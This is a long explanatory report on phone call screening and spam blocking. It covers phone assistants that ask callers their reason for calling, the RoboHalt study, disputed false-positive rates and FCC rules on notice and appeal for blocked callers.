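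Softer wording can also discourage people from answering. In the survey, 83% said they would answer a call with no label, but only 52% would if the screen said "Unverified Caller". Nearly half of American calls arrive without a signature, so if phones marked them all this way, far fewer people could end up answering the rural clinic's calls. The diary results are less worrying, since participants answered 22% of unverified calls and 24% of unlabelled ones. The survey is the weaker evidence because it asked people how they would respond to a picture.

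Labels also work differently for people who cannot see them. Nine of ten visually impaired interviewees had never heard a spam warning read aloud. Among the 31 survey participants with a visual impairment, 32% said they would answer a "Potential Spam" call, compared with 9% of sighted participants. For verified calls, the figures were 77% and 92%.

A filter's misses also matter because people draw conclusions from a reassuring label or the absence of a warning. One diary participant answered a verified call from an unknown Florida number because he had once lived there, although he knew it might be spam. A scammer who rents a number and correctly receives an A-level attestation would benefit from the same reasoning. Munyaka and colleagues argue that people who are going to answer such calls anyway should at least be somewhat suspicious.

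### How a phone questions a caller

An assistant that answers the phone can get the caller's own explanation for the call, which a label lacks. *Make unknown callers explain why they're calling* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that iPhones, Google's Pixel phones and Samsung's Galaxy phones all offered this by October 2026. Consumer groups recommend it. *How to screen calls on your iPhone, Android phone and landline*, Morgan's October 2026 guide for the British consumer group Which?, suggests it after reporting that complaints to the UK's data-protection regulator about automated calls rose from 1,374 in July to 3,684 in September.

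Google's version is called Call Screen, and Google leaves it off until the owner turns it on. Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them* describes how it works on a Pixel phone with automatic screening:

1. The phone checks the number against the owner's contacts. Saved numbers ring as usual, and the owner's settings determine which other calls it screens: suspected spam, possibly faked numbers, or all first-time callers.
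2. The owner gets a silent notification that the phone is screening a call. An assistant answers and asks who is calling and why.
3. The phone turns the caller's reply into text, which the owner can read as the caller speaks.
4. If the assistant decides that the call is spam, the phone hangs up. Otherwise it rings and shows what the caller said.

The phone does all this itself and keeps the transcript, and a recording if the owner wants one. The owner can also start the process manually while the phone is ringing and steer it with ready-made replies. If she taps "Is it urgent?", the assistant asks whether the caller needs to reach her urgently. If she taps "Report as spam", it asks the caller to take her number off their list and says goodbye. A newer option writes replies to fit what the caller has said, though Google warns that these may be inaccurate.

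Apple introduced Call Screening with iOS 26 in 2025 and kept it in iOS 27. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* lists three settings for calls from unsaved numbers. "Never" lets them ring, "Silence" sends them to voicemail, and "Ask Reason for Calling" has the phone answer before it rings. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, then asks for the caller's name and reason for calling in the phone's default language. Once the caller gives them, the phone rings and the owner can answer or ignore the call (Apple, 2025).

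Apple's instructions include no step where the phone judges whether the caller's reason is good, so the owner decides about anyone who replies. CloudCall, which sells calling software to businesses, tells its customers that the call typically goes to voicemail or drops if the caller says nothing useful within a few seconds. On a Pixel, the assistant can also hang up on a caller who does reply, which effectively blocks the call but leaves a transcript in the call history.

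How the Pixel assistant decides which calls to put through matters to a clinic with a bad label. Pandit, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tested the assistant in spring 2022 for *Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction*. They called a Pixel phone, displaying first about 200 business numbers from the Yellow Pages and then the 200 numbers that had drawn the most complaints to the FTC in a week. With each number, they tried an ordinary request such as making an appointment, a recording of a real robocall, and silence. The phone put through every call from a displayed business number, including all the robocalls. When the displayed number had drawn complaints, it blocked 52.2% of calls, put through 31.5% with a warning and put through the rest without one. These shares were the same for all three scripts.

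So the assistant asked a question, but the caller's answer did not affect whether it hung up. It would have hung up on a clinic whose number had a bad record, whatever the clinic said, and let through a scammer whose number had a clean one. Google may have changed this since 2022. It now says in its instructions that the assistant decides whether a call is spam after asking, but not what the assistant takes into account.

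Owners can exempt callers they expect from screening by saving their numbers. Apple advises doing this for a child's school and a doctor's office, although it fails if the doctor's office sends reminders from a different number. Apple also switches screening off for 24 hours after a call to the emergency services, presumably so that a dispatcher can ring back.

The evidence doesn't support the common worry that answering tells spammers the line is active. A reader's comment expressing this worry under MacRumors' *Get your iPhone to Ask Callers Who They Are Before You Answer* had 27 votes. In Civil Beat's *Does Ignoring Robocalls Make Them Stop?* (2020), Prasad's group reported from its 11-month study that answering robocalls had no effect on how many arrived later. When Infobip's decoy numbers began answering calls with a recorded warning, their traffic fell.

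### An assistant that tests for a human

Pandit and colleagues built their own assistant, RoboHalt, which judges callers by their answers. It puts saved numbers straight through, blocks blacklisted numbers and answers all other calls. After a greeting, it picks at random from a pool of questions that would sound normal at the start of a phone call. It may ask the caller to hold, repeat something or speak up. It may also ask whom they want to reach or how the weather is. Separate small models check whether each response fits. For instance, the caller should stay quiet when asked to hold and get louder when asked to speak up. RoboHalt combines the results and decides after two to five questions.

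A recording cannot follow such instructions. RoboHalt blocked 95% of 144 calls that played real robocall messages, and did almost as well when the recording waited for it to finish speaking. It blocked 91% of 300 calls from a program that gave plausible answers in random order. Testers who had studied its questions and prepared recordings got 16% of their calls through. They also found that repeating "I want to talk to Jessica" in reply to everything usually worked, because the sentence fits many questions. The researchers say a simple check for repetition would fix this.

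To test honest callers, the researchers asked 40 people to make four calls each through a web page. RoboHalt wrongly blocked 13 of the 160 calls, or 8.1%. In ten of those, the caller had stayed silent instead of answering every question. The researchers expect people to get used to it, and note that only 4 of the 80 third and fourth calls failed. That means 9 of the 80 first and second calls failed, or about 11%. This is the better estimate for a nurse who has never encountered such an assistant, though the participants had an advantage over her because the researchers had explained RoboHalt's purpose beforehand.

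The callers spent a median of 19 seconds with RoboHalt, and one spent 90. About 89% said they would like to use such a system often, but they were students and their relatives making pretend calls, and they were rating something that would protect them from other people's calls. Pandit and colleagues think a wrong block does little harm because the call goes to voicemail with a transcript, and people often ignore unknown numbers anyway. Their reasoning holds for a reminder but not for an urgent call.

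### Callers who cannot easily explain themselves

Screening moves work from the recipient to the caller. In Daily Press' *A new app screens phone calls* (2026), a woman who makes calls for work complained to an advice column that she had to give her name and reason and then wait, sometimes only to reach voicemail. The columnist, who reported getting 10 or 11 spam calls in a working day, sympathised more with the people who screen. In *Call Screening has made a big difference to my iPhone experience*, Lovejoy (2026) credits the feature with protecting him from a growing number of spam calls. The woman's complaint and Lovejoy's praise may both be right, since screening inconveniences callers and benefits recipients.

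Some callers hang up as soon as they hear a machine. Upfirst, which sells AI receptionists to businesses, analysed more than 450,000 calls answered by 503 of its receptionists. ANI's *AI Customer Service* (2026) reports that most hang-ups came in the first seconds, before the caller had interacted with the AI, and that the receptionist's settings explained only about 13% of the variation in hang-up rates. Hang-ups were less common when the greeting disclosed the AI. These people were ringing businesses, where they may expect a machine, whereas someone ringing a friend's mobile has more reason to think she has reached voicemail or a wrong number.

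A nurse with ten seconds between patients can answer Apple's single question if the phone then rings and somebody picks up quickly, but she would run out of time with RoboHalt. She also has to decide what to say, knowing that her words will appear on a screen. "I have your test results" gets attention but may reveal too much to whoever is holding the phone. "It's a personal matter, please pick up" protects the patient's privacy, but a scammer could say the same thing. If the owner has chosen "Silence", the nurse cannot explain anything until she reaches voicemail.

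A caller with a strong accent or a speech impairment depends on accurate transcription. Google acknowledges that Call Screen won't always fully understand or transcribe what a caller says. RoboHalt's errors on its "please repeat that" question all came from wrong transcripts. Everyone in that study had to be fluent in English, so the error rate for callers who aren't fluent is probably higher than the 8.1% it found. Someone with a stammer may need several seconds to begin speaking, and an unproductive call goes to voicemail at about that point. Even if the phone rings, the owner sees garbled text instead of hearing a friend's voice she might have recognised. A phone set to English will also ask its questions in English, even if the caller speaks only Portuguese.

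The pollster can easily answer that she is conducting a survey. The owner reads this and declines, so for the owner the screener has worked perfectly. But the people who use the survey lose a response, and the results could be skewed if people who screen their calls differ in age or opinions from those who don't. A pollster who notices this has an incentive to give a vaguer reason, which would make the transcripts less useful to everybody.

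A bank's automated fraud alert can't answer questions. On an iPhone, it might get through if the recording happens to give the bank's name just after Siri's question, but a recorded scam that opened with the same words would produce the same transcript. RoboHalt would block the alert unless the bank's number was on its list of trusted callers. This would be correct by RoboHalt's own standard, because it tests whether the caller is a person, not whether the call is welcome. Pandit and colleagues say it cannot stop unwanted calls from live people.

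### Warnings during the call

A human scammer who gives a good reason for calling will reach the patient, so the last chance to intervene is during the conversation. Software on the phone can listen and warn her when the caller starts to sound like a fraudster, for example by asking her to move money to a "safe" account. This restricts her least, because she has already answered and can carry on talking if she thinks the warning is wrong. The software also has far more evidence than a network that has only phone numbers.

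But the software has to listen to private conversations, and it must recognise the fraud before she pays. She also has to judge the warning while the scammer is still talking to her. He can tell her to expect it, or claim it proves her phone has been hacked. False alarms are also a problem, since most calls are honest. If one call in a hundred was fraudulent, about five out of six warnings from the detector imagined earlier would be wrong. A genuine call from a bank's fraud department is among the most likely to set it off, and a patient who hangs up on that call may lose money because of the warning.

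Neither of the user studies tested warnings of this kind. Their results suggest that many people would act on a warning quickly, but someone five minutes into a call is in a very different position from someone looking at a ringing phone.

### When the caller is an AI

In February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Anyone who uses them to call mobile phones therefore needs the same consent as callers who play recordings, even if the AI can hold a conversation. AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the agency was considering a conservative group's request to relax its rules for political calls, including those with AI voices.

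The ruling came before ordinary people had AI agents that could telephone for them. Google's *Learn about Call Assist on your Pixel phone* says that a Pixel can wait on hold for its owner. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google announced that its Gemini assistant could place calls for users, and began to offer this free in six countries, including the United States, Japan and India. Rosenberg, a consultant who sells AI receptionists, advises shopkeepers not to hang up on these callers, because each is calling for a customer. But an agent that rings a plumber's mobile to book a repair uses an artificial voice, and the plumber may never have consented to such calls. Because the rule depends on the voice and the consent, a literal reading could cover this call as well as a scam.

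Screeners have a similar difficulty. Testing for human conversation made sense when automated callers mostly played recordings, and Pandit and colleagues excluded callers with conversational AI from RoboHalt's task because they thought such systems were rare and expensive. But one of their own testers beat RoboHalt with a simple program. The tester spent about half an hour collecting RoboHalt's questions, sorted them into types and prepared a spoken answer for each. During a call, a commercial transcription service turned the question into text, and the program picked an answer by matching keywords, without understanding the question. This got 67% of 100 calls through, rising to 96% when the program stopped waiting for the full transcript. The agents available now are much more capable than that program.

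The researchers suggest distorting the assistant's questions slightly, so that people can understand them but transcription software gets them wrong. This might work for a while, but it would also defeat honest agents, and deaf callers who read live captions would get the wrong text.

Even a perfect test for AI would be a wrong way to detect spam, because many scammers are human and a person who cannot speak may use a synthetic voice to ring her doctor. If the screener also blocks callers that say they are AI when asked, the plumber's customer would lose his booking because his agent told the truth, while scammers would program their agents to lie. A screener does better to ask whom the agent is calling for and why, as it would ask a human assistant, though it cannot check the answer from the conversation alone.

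## How many legitimate calls are stopped, and whom it hurts

A silently blocked call leaves no record on the recipient's phone, whereas a screening assistant that misjudges a caller usually leaves a transcript. Estimates of how many calls are wrongly blocked vary widely. Phone companies and their analytics firms cite about two in a thousand, and debt collectors cite one in five. Much of the gap arises because the two sides count different things and divide by different totals.

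### What counts as a wrongful block

In its September 2026 scorecard proposal, the FCC defines the false positive rate as "the rate at which legitimate calls are mistakenly blocked". That is the number of legitimate calls blocked divided by the total number of legitimate calls. Few published figures are calculated this way.

Imagine a million calls, of which 3.2% are bad robocalls. (That is the robocall share TransNexus reported for August 2026.) Everything else is legitimate, including wanted automated calls such as reminders. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the 32,000 bad calls and stops 0.2% of the 968,000 legitimate ones. It then makes 28,800 correct blocks and 1,936 wrong ones. The error rate depends on the denominator:

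| Wrong blocks as a share of | Number of calls | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,000,000 | 0.19% |
| Legitimate calls | 968,000 | 0.20% |
| Blocked calls | 30,736 | 6.3% |
| Legitimate automated calls, if these are 5% of legitimate calls and suffer all the errors | 48,400 | 4.0% |

About one blocked call in 16 is legitimate, even though the filter stops only one legitimate call in 500. The share of blocked calls that are legitimate depends heavily on how much spam there is. First Orion told the FCC in 2020 that it identified 25% to 30% of traffic as scam calls. If 30% of a million calls were bad, the same filter would correctly block 270,000 calls and wrongly block 1,400, or about one mistake in every 190 blocks.

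Counting the legitimate calls that are blocked also requires someone to decide which calls were legitimate. A recipient may not consider a lawful call legitimate, such as one from a debt collector. Sprint told the FCC that a carrier cannot know whether a customer consented to a call, according to TransNexus' *Industry comments for robocall blocking report*, a summary of 28 filings from January 2020. The caller will probably count every block as an error, while the phone company usually relies on its own investigation.

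### The conflict in the FCC's 2020 report

The FCC's *Report on Call Blocking* came out in June 2020, a year after the agency allowed blocking by default. Long extracts published by Commsrisk include these figures:

| Who reported it | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | "far lower than one percent" | Wrong blocks, with no denominator given |
| TNS | 0.2% | Rated calls that turned out to be false positives |
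| Nomorobo | 0.21% in January 2020 | False positives on landlines |
| First Orion | A fraction of 1% | False positives and false negatives among analysed calls |
| ACA International, a debt collectors' trade group | 21% | Lawful calls blocked in a test |
| Encore Capital Group, a debt buyer | 45% | Phone numbers rated severe or high risk |
| One credit union | Over 100,000 in three months | Calls blocked by two providers |

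Sources differ on what TNS's 0.2% error rate is a share of. The FCC describes it as a share of the calls TNS rated. TransNexus' *Robocall blocking report reply comments*, which summarises 33 further filings, gives it as a share of calls from high-risk numbers. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, applies it to blocked calls and estimates that Hiya could have wrongly blocked 1.6 million of the nearly 800 million calls it stopped in 2019. In the million-call example, if 0.2% of blocked calls were errors, about 58 calls would be wrongly blocked instead of 1,936.

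### How the operators count

Most of the operators' figures depend on people complaining. TNS based its estimate on customer feedback. When AT&T blocks a call in its network, it plays the caller a recorded message with a number to call if they think the block is a mistake. By early 2020, AT&T had received complaints about roughly 30 phone numbers. It investigated, found 27 of the complaints unsubstantiated and kept blocking those numbers.

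That leaves about three numbers blocked in error, which is very few for a programme that AT&T estimates had stopped almost six billion calls since 2016. A low error rate is plausible because AT&T's investigators call each suspicious number before blocking it. But AT&T judged the complaints itself, and the count could include only callers who heard the message and acted on it. The 30 complaints also don't cover the more than four billion other calls that AT&T's optional Call Protect service had blocked or labelled.

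The problem is clearest in Canada. In 2020 Bell Canada began a trial in which AI flagged unusual traffic, and Bell blocked related calls after a review confirmed fraud. CRTC (2020), the telecoms regulator's decision, records Bell's statement that it stopped more than 66 million calls in the first 31 days and received no reports of false positives. Cloud Communications' *Bell Canada* puts the total by the end of the trial at more than 1.2 billion, still "without a false positive". But Consumers Council's *Bell gets 90 day trial to use AI to block scam calls* quotes the explanation that neither the caller nor the intended recipient would be told when a call was blocked.

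It is hard to believe that Bell made no mistakes in 1.2 billion blocks, though its safeguards may well have kept errors rare, and fraud is a narrower target than unwanted calls in general. The count of zero is better evidence that nobody was in a position to notice mistakes. When the regulator made Bell's permission to block calls permanent, it required Bell to give other phone companies a contact for reporting false positives.

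Operators also reject many of the error reports they receive. First Orion told the FCC that only about a third of reported errors were real. That figure may be right, since people also complain about correct labels, but outsiders cannot check the other two-thirds.

### How the callers count

ACA's 21% comes from Number Sentry's *Accounts Receivable Management Outbound Calling Study* (2020). Over three weeks in February 2020, Number Sentry placed 223,711 test calls from 561 numbers that debt collectors were using. The calls went to 20 mobile networks, four cable phone companies and ten call-blocking apps. Filters blocked 47,704 of the calls, or 21.3%.

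One strength of the method is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a missed call. The FCC suggested that the blocking may have matched options consumers had chosen. That objection is weaker for the carriers, because Number Sentry used default settings throughout, but it still applies to the apps, which people install to block calls.

For a typical mobile customer, 14.4% or less is a better estimate than the 21.3% average. The four largest mobile carriers blocked 14.4% of the calls, smaller mobile carriers 9.1% and the apps about 20%. Since these are all below the average, the cable companies must have blocked considerably more, although they have fewer subscribers. Number Sentry, which funded the study, sells help with managing blocked numbers. The study does not describe any check that the collectors used their phone numbers lawfully.

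In Number Sentry's tests, filters labelled 57,465 calls, or 25.7% of all test calls. Number Sentry in places describes the 25.7% as a share of the calls that got through, and ACA International (2020) and the FCC repeat this error. The correct share of unblocked calls is about a third. One app labelled a debt collector "Scummer". Number Sentry judged 24.2% of the labels to be wrong, counting "Telemarketer" as an error but "Debt Collector" as accurate.

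Encore's 45% matches the main result of Numeracle's *The Perception of Collections Industry Phone Numbers* (2019), which measured the risk ratings of phone numbers rather than how many calls filters blocked. Five collection firms volunteered ten phone numbers each. Numeracle averaged the ratings from several analytics sources and found 9% of the numbers at severe risk and 36% at high risk, but a number with a bad rating may carry few calls. Numeracle sells a remedy for bad labels, and firms that already had trouble with labels were presumably more willing to volunteer.

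The credit union's 100,000 blocked calls were reported without the total number it made, so they could be most of its calls or a small share. The same is true of the 97,006 calls that, according to ACA, filters blocked or mislabelled in one week for a single member. Callers may also miscount their blocked calls. The American Bankers Association said that banks get a busy signal when a carrier blocks their calls, which a dialler can easily mistake for a patient or customer being on another call. Verizon's Call Filter app sends blocked calls to voicemail, where they look like calls that somebody chose not to answer.

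### What has come out since

The FCC published its second report a year later, on 29 June 2021. TLP's *FCC Releases Second Call Blocking Report* (2021) notes that the report drew on comments from 28 parties and discussed the possible mislabelling of 911 calls. According to Fox and Garvin, in *TCPA Regulatory Update*, the FCC report again noted that phone companies and analytics firms reported few false positives. This did little to settle the dispute, because users were no better able to report calls they had not seen.

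*Critical Insights into Subscriber Robocall Perceptions* (2021), however, reports that 43% of American adults surveyed in May 2021 had already missed at least one important call that year because it was marked as spam. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, the share was 53%. The consumer research company Kantar surveyed 1,062 adults under 65 for the report by Transaction Network Services (TNS).

This result could be consistent with TNS's own figure of 0.2%. If a filter wrongly marked a random 0.2% of legitimate calls, someone who received 281 of them, or about two a day from January to early May, would have a 43% chance of at least one error. However, the survey asked only about important calls, and respondents could report only the errors they had found out about. Both limits suggest an error rate above 0.2%, unless people blamed the label for calls they missed for other reasons. TNS also sells services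 that identify legitimate callers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The more recent figures that Hiya, First Orion and CallSphere use in their marketing mostly measure how many people answer, which their customers pay to improve, rather than how many legitimate calls a filter stopped. After Unified Office complained about labels on its customers' calls, Commsrisk argued that only the three big analytics firms have the data needed to judge their accuracy, and that nobody in the United States seems to regulate their error rates. The FCC's September 2026 request for sources of data on erroneous blocking suggests that little has changed.

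### Could both sides be right?

Part of the conflict arises because the errors don't fall equally on all callers. An engine is unlikely to flag a neighbour who makes a few calls a day. It is more likely to flag a clinic, a bank or a debt collector, because they make many short calls to people who often don't answer, and some of those people complain. If all 1,936 errors in the example fall on automated callers, those callers lose 4% of their calls while the overall false positive rate stays at 0.2%.

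Four per cent is still far below 21%. But debt collectors could lose 21% of their calls while the overall rate was only 0.2%, if they made just under 1% of legitimate calls and all the errors fell on them. In practice, errors also affect banks and surveys, so this cannot fully explain the gap. The operators' counts are probably also too low, and the collectors' count includes many calls that recipients were glad to miss.

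The errors are also concentrated on certain numbers, because engines mostly score and block numbers rather than individual calls. Suppose the 48,400 legitimate automated calls come from 100 callers, each making 484 calls from one number. Blocking four of those numbers completely produces exactly 1,936 wrong blocks. The average loss is 4% of calls per caller, but the whole loss falls on four callers, who have all their calls blocked.

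Whether errors affect individual calls or whole numbers matters for a clinic that reminds each patient twice. If 4% of calls were wrongly blocked, each independently of the others, both reminders would fail for about one patient in 600. If the errors come from blocks on numbers, both fail for one patient in 25, because the second reminder comes from the same blocked number. A block on one carrier's network affects only that carrier's customers, so the clinic would probably lose contact with some patients and still reach the rest, which makes the fault harder to spot than a complete failure.

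Numbers also gain and lose blocks and labels over time. In Number Sentry's test, 12.6% of the numbers changed status in a month. Just over half of those, or about one in 15 of all the numbers tested, went from clean to blocked or labelled. The bankers compared fixing their numbers to "whack-a-mole" because the problem soon returned.

### Who loses calls

Banks and credit unions have some of the best-documented complaints. In a 2021 letter to the FCC, the American Bankers Association listed fraud alerts, data breach notices and late payment warnings among the calls at risk of being blocked. Banks often make many calls in a short time, as they must when a breach affects thousands of customers. Customers who miss a fraud alert because it was wrongly blocked can lose money to the kind of fraud that blocking is meant to prevent.

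Emergency services have reported few blocked calls, but those cases are serious. When a 911 call drops, the emergency centre tries to ring back. NENA, the association for 911 services, told the FCC that it knew of some blocked callbacks, but only from anecdotes. TNS had seen a few blocked calls from emergency centres and attributed them to the centres showing invalid numbers. T-Mobile reduces the risk by turning off its blocking for a while after a customer calls 911. Alarm companies said that carriers had blocked calls from their monitoring stations or labelled them as fraud.

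Survey researchers worry about who is missing from their results. NORC, which runs the National Immunization Survey for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said analytics firms were labelling its calls as spam, its completion rate had fallen and nobody in the industry seemed accountable. RTI International, another federal contractor, also reported blocked and mislabelled calls. TransNexus's summaries of the two accounts don't show how much of the damage filters caused. One reason this is hard to measure, according to AAPOR (2018), the American association of survey researchers, is that apps filter calls in different ways. Some send a call to voicemail, some pick up and hang up, and some only mute the ringer. A survey company could record these as three different outcomes, although a filter caused all of them.

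Debt collectors argue that blocking also hurts the people who don't want their calls. Encore said that collectors typically try to reach a debtor 17 times before they sue, so blocked calls would put more people in court. The American Consumer Institute cited a study in which fewer collection calls led to a 50% to 70% rise in the number of debtors more than 90 days overdue. Encore has a financial interest in this argument, but the argument may still be true for some debtors. But calling people 17 times also helps explain why they install blocking apps.

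Medical calls come up often in arguments about blocking, but there is little evidence about them. No hospital or doctors' group appears among the 61 filings that TransNexus summarised. Perhaps filters rarely stop medical calls, or perhaps clinics blame the resulting missed appointments on forgetful patients. The bankers' letter quotes the US Senate's view that some calls "can have life or death consequences for the intended recipient", which is a reason to count blocked medical calls but doesn't show how many there are.

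### Blocked or ignored

Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows why an unanswered call is poor evidence of a block. *Community-engaged COVID-19 contact tracing initiative in Chicago* (Kim, McWhirter and colleagues, 2026) examined records for 38,086 people whom the city tried to reach between September 2020 and the end of 2021. Tracers completed 47.9% of the interviews, people refused 6.4%, and 45.7% remained incomplete. Incomplete cases were more common among Hispanic contacts (49.0%) than white contacts (42.5%).

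The incomplete group includes people with wrong or missing phone numbers as well as people who did not pick up. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hesitated to answer because of telemarketing and phone fraud, and that language difficulties and fear about immigration status may explain the higher figure among Hispanic people. They did not measure blocking, so filters may or may not have stopped some of these calls.

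*Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* reports that tracers in New Haven, Connecticut, phoned 1,160 people with COVID-19, and that 201 of them (17%) neither answered nor rang back. A larger group, 527 people, never got a call because their numbers were missing or wrong. Several volunteers interviewed for *Implementation of a volunteer contact tracing program for COVID-19* (Shelby, Hennein and colleagues, 2021) said that people were more likely to answer in the afternoon or evening. This pattern fits missed or ignored calls better than a block on the health department's number, which would normally last all day.

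In TNS's 2021 survey, 77% of respondents said they never answered calls from numbers they didn't recognise. If that is even roughly true, ignored calls far outnumber wrongly blocked ones. Scam callers deserve much of the blame, so these calls go unanswered partly because filters block too little. A filter that stopped more scams might eventually make people more willing to answer, which would help contact tracers and pollsters.

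### Weighing the two kinds of error

Verizon told the FCC that its algorithms were rarely wrong when they identified a call as spam, but that they let through more spam than the company or its customers wanted. Verizon could catch more by blocking calls at a lower level of suspicion, but it would also block more legitimate calls. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

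In TNS's survey, 68% of respondents said it was more frustrating to miss an important call because it was wrongly blocked than to answer an unwanted robocall. This doesn't show that people want less blocking, because blocking may stop many robocalls for each important call it stops by mistake. In an earlier TNS survey, from June 2019, most respondents wanted carriers to block high-risk calls automatically and send nuisance calls to voicemail, but did not want carriers to block every caller outside their contacts.

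Altwlkany and colleagues cite $1.1 billion in reported phone-fraud losses for 2025. Divided among that year's roughly 29.6 billion scam and telemarketing robocalls, this is about 3.7 cents per call. At this rate, the 28,800 correct blocks in the example would prevent about $1,070 in losses, or 55 cents for each of the 1,936 wrong blocks. If people would also pay ten cents to avoid the annoyance of each robocall, the benefit rises to about $2 per wrong block. On these rough assumptions, blocking does more good than harm if the average wrong block costs less than $2.

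The true threshold could be several times higher or lower. The $1.1 billion leaves out unreported losses but includes fraud by live callers. It also counts only losses that occurred despite existing filters, and the calls those filters stopped may have been more or less dangerous. The harm from a wrong block varies even more. A blocked survey call barely affects the recipient, while a wasted appointment costs a clinic far more than $2. If one blocked fraud alert allowed a theft of $1,835, the median reported loss to phone fraud in 2025, that loss would cancel the savings from about 49,000 correct blocks.

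Blocking probably does more good than harm when it targets numbers that investigators have checked, as in AT&T's network programme. This is much less clear for automatic blocks based on call volume and complaints, which are more likely to stop calls from banks and clinics as well as telemarketers. An average over all calls would hide this difference.

For a real comparison, phone companies could take a random sample of blocked calls and ask the intended recipients the next day whether they had wanted the call. A thousand answers, each about a different blocked number, would be enough to show whether the share of blocked numbers belonging to wanted callers was closer to 6% or 0.2%. To get the share of calls, companies would need to weight the answers by the number of calls blocked from each number. They would also need to report blocks the customer chose separately from blocks that were on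 by default.

Researchers with no product to sell could also repeat Number Sentry's test with numbers belonging to clinics, schools, banks and emergency centres, and weight the results by each carrier's number of subscribers. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to find out what happened after some of the calls were blocked, for example by comparing missed appointments among patients whose reminders did and did not get through.

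In 2020, consumer groups asked the FCC to require phone companies to report on their blocking rather than leave reporting voluntary. The FCC now suggests including the false positive rate in its scorecard, which would at least stop a company from earning a top score by blocking everything. But the agency stresses that the scorecard will use existing data and create no new requirements for phone companies. Those data come largely from complaints about calls that someone noticed were missing.

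## Notice and appeal for blocked callers

A clinic can contest a wrongful block only if it knows the block happened. It also needs to know which company blocked the call and why, to send a relevant complaint to the right place. Then the company has to reverse the block. US rules address all three needs, but they do far more for callers when a phone company blocks their calls than when it labels them.

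### What the rules require

The current rules are in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A terminating provider that uses an analytics program to block a call must immediately send a response code back towards the caller, and every phone company on the route must pass it on. Intermediate providers that refuse a call themselves do not have to send a code. The FCC's *Eighth Report and Order* (2025) also exempts blocks based on a do-not-originate list, and blocks made without analytics at the request of a customer or the FCC.

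The clinic contests a block through a single point of contact, which the terminating provider must publish on its website. The provider may not charge for reporting, investigating or resolving a complaint made in good faith. If it agrees that the block was wrong, it must promptly stop blocking the number "unless circumstances change". The provider therefore judges its own mistakes, and the only outside remedy the FCC offers is a complaint or petition to the agency.

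Many callers wanted companies to resolve disputes within 24 hours. In its *Fourth Report and Order*, the FCC (2020) required only a status update in that time, because some disputes take longer and small companies might otherwise stop blocking calls. The order applies this requirement to blocking disputes, but the rule as worded applies it to disputes about caller ID authentication. The FCC also declined to make companies report how many complaints they receive or how they resolve them, and suggested that callers collect such data themselves.

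The patient gets no notice of a block. She can ask her phone company for a free list of the calls it blocked in the previous 28 days, with each caller's number and the date and time, and the company must provide it within three business days. One small carrier estimated that a list would take two hours of staff time per customer. The list includes only calls stopped by blocking that the customer can switch on or off, not calls that the company blocks for everyone because it considers them highly likely to be illegal.

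The FCC reasoned that customers could do nothing with a list of those calls, since they cannot opt out of the blocking. But elsewhere in the same order, it says that customers who dislike such blocking can change phone companies. A list would help them decide whether to do so. The agency was also reassured by AT&T's report that no consumer had complained about its network blocking, although people rarely notice calls that never reach them.

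### What the response code tells a caller

When a phone company rejects an INVITE request, it sends back a three-digit number and a short phrase, as a web server returns "404 Not Found" for a missing page. For years, many companies answered blocked calls with 603 "Decline", a code that predates analytics-based blocking. A clinic that received it could not tell from the code whether the patient or a filter had rejected the call, or which company was responsible.

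Engineers defined two more-specific codes, 607 in 2017 and 608 in 2019. Code 607 means the person called has indicated that the call is unwanted. Code 608 means an intermediary, such as an analytics engine, rejected the call. A 608 response can include a jCard, a digital business card with the blocking company's contact details.

In 2020 the FCC saw no need to require contact details in the notice, partly because it understood that the 608 standard already required them. By 2025 it described the jCard, which carries those details, as optional and found that the few companies using 608 left it out. Callers who received these notices learned that analytics had blocked a call, but not who ran the analytics or how to object.

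The newer code, 603+, keeps the number 603 but replaces "Decline" with "Network Blocked". It also adds a Reason header, a line of text that software can read. Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ FAQ*, from a carrier that serves business callers, gives a sample with these parts:

| Part of the header | What it tells the caller |
|---|---|
| SIP | The code that follows belongs to the SIP protocol |
| cause=603 | The response code (the plus sign is only part of the name) |
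| v=analytics1 | Analytics caused the block, and the notice uses version 1 of the format |
| url= and a web address | Where to dispute the block; a phone number or email address can replace it |
| id=12345 | Presumably the blocking company, since Bandwidth lists its identity among the contents |
| location=LN | Where on the route the block happened; LN normally means the public network serving the local user, here the patient's |

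This tells the clinic whom to contact, but very little about why its call failed. The FCC says that callers will learn "when and why" a company blocked them, yet the only reason in the sample is that analytics blocked the call. The clinic has to ask whether the problem was its call volume, a few complaints or a missing signature.

A terminating provider without SIP cannot send a 603+ notice and must instead return code 21 in ISUP, the part of the older signalling that sets up and ends calls. Code 21 has other uses, so the FCC warns that it does not prove a block and is only a reason to investigate. When a 603+ notice crosses an old link, the company there converts it to code 21, which has no room for the contact details. The next SIP network may convert that to a plain 603 if it cannot tell what the code meant. The rural clinic whose carrier still uses an old switch is therefore unlikely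 to receive the contact details, just as its calls lose their signatures.

### The dispute over the codes

In December 2020 the FCC ordered phone companies to notify blocked callers with code 607 or 608 on internet-based networks, and code 21 on older ones, from 1 January 2022. Banks, credit unions and debt collectors had asked for immediate notice so that they could contest a block quickly, or reach the customer some other way while they waited. A bank with an urgent fraud alert may care more about reaching the customer by text message than about winning the dispute.

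USTelecom, the carriers' trade group, petitioned the FCC in May 2021 to reconsider and let companies use other methods, including 603. According to TransNexus' *FCC changes immediate call blocking notification order*, USTelecom argued that companies would not be ready to send the new codes, 607 and 608, and would have to stop blocking illegal robocalls. TransNexus' *The ongoing debate over call blocking notification rules* summarises the replies. Lumen, a large carrier, said its equipment vendors considered implementing them a major undertaking. The Ad Hoc Telecom Users Committee, which represents business callers, answered that the codes were not complex and that USTelecom had offered no evidence that carriers would miss the deadline.

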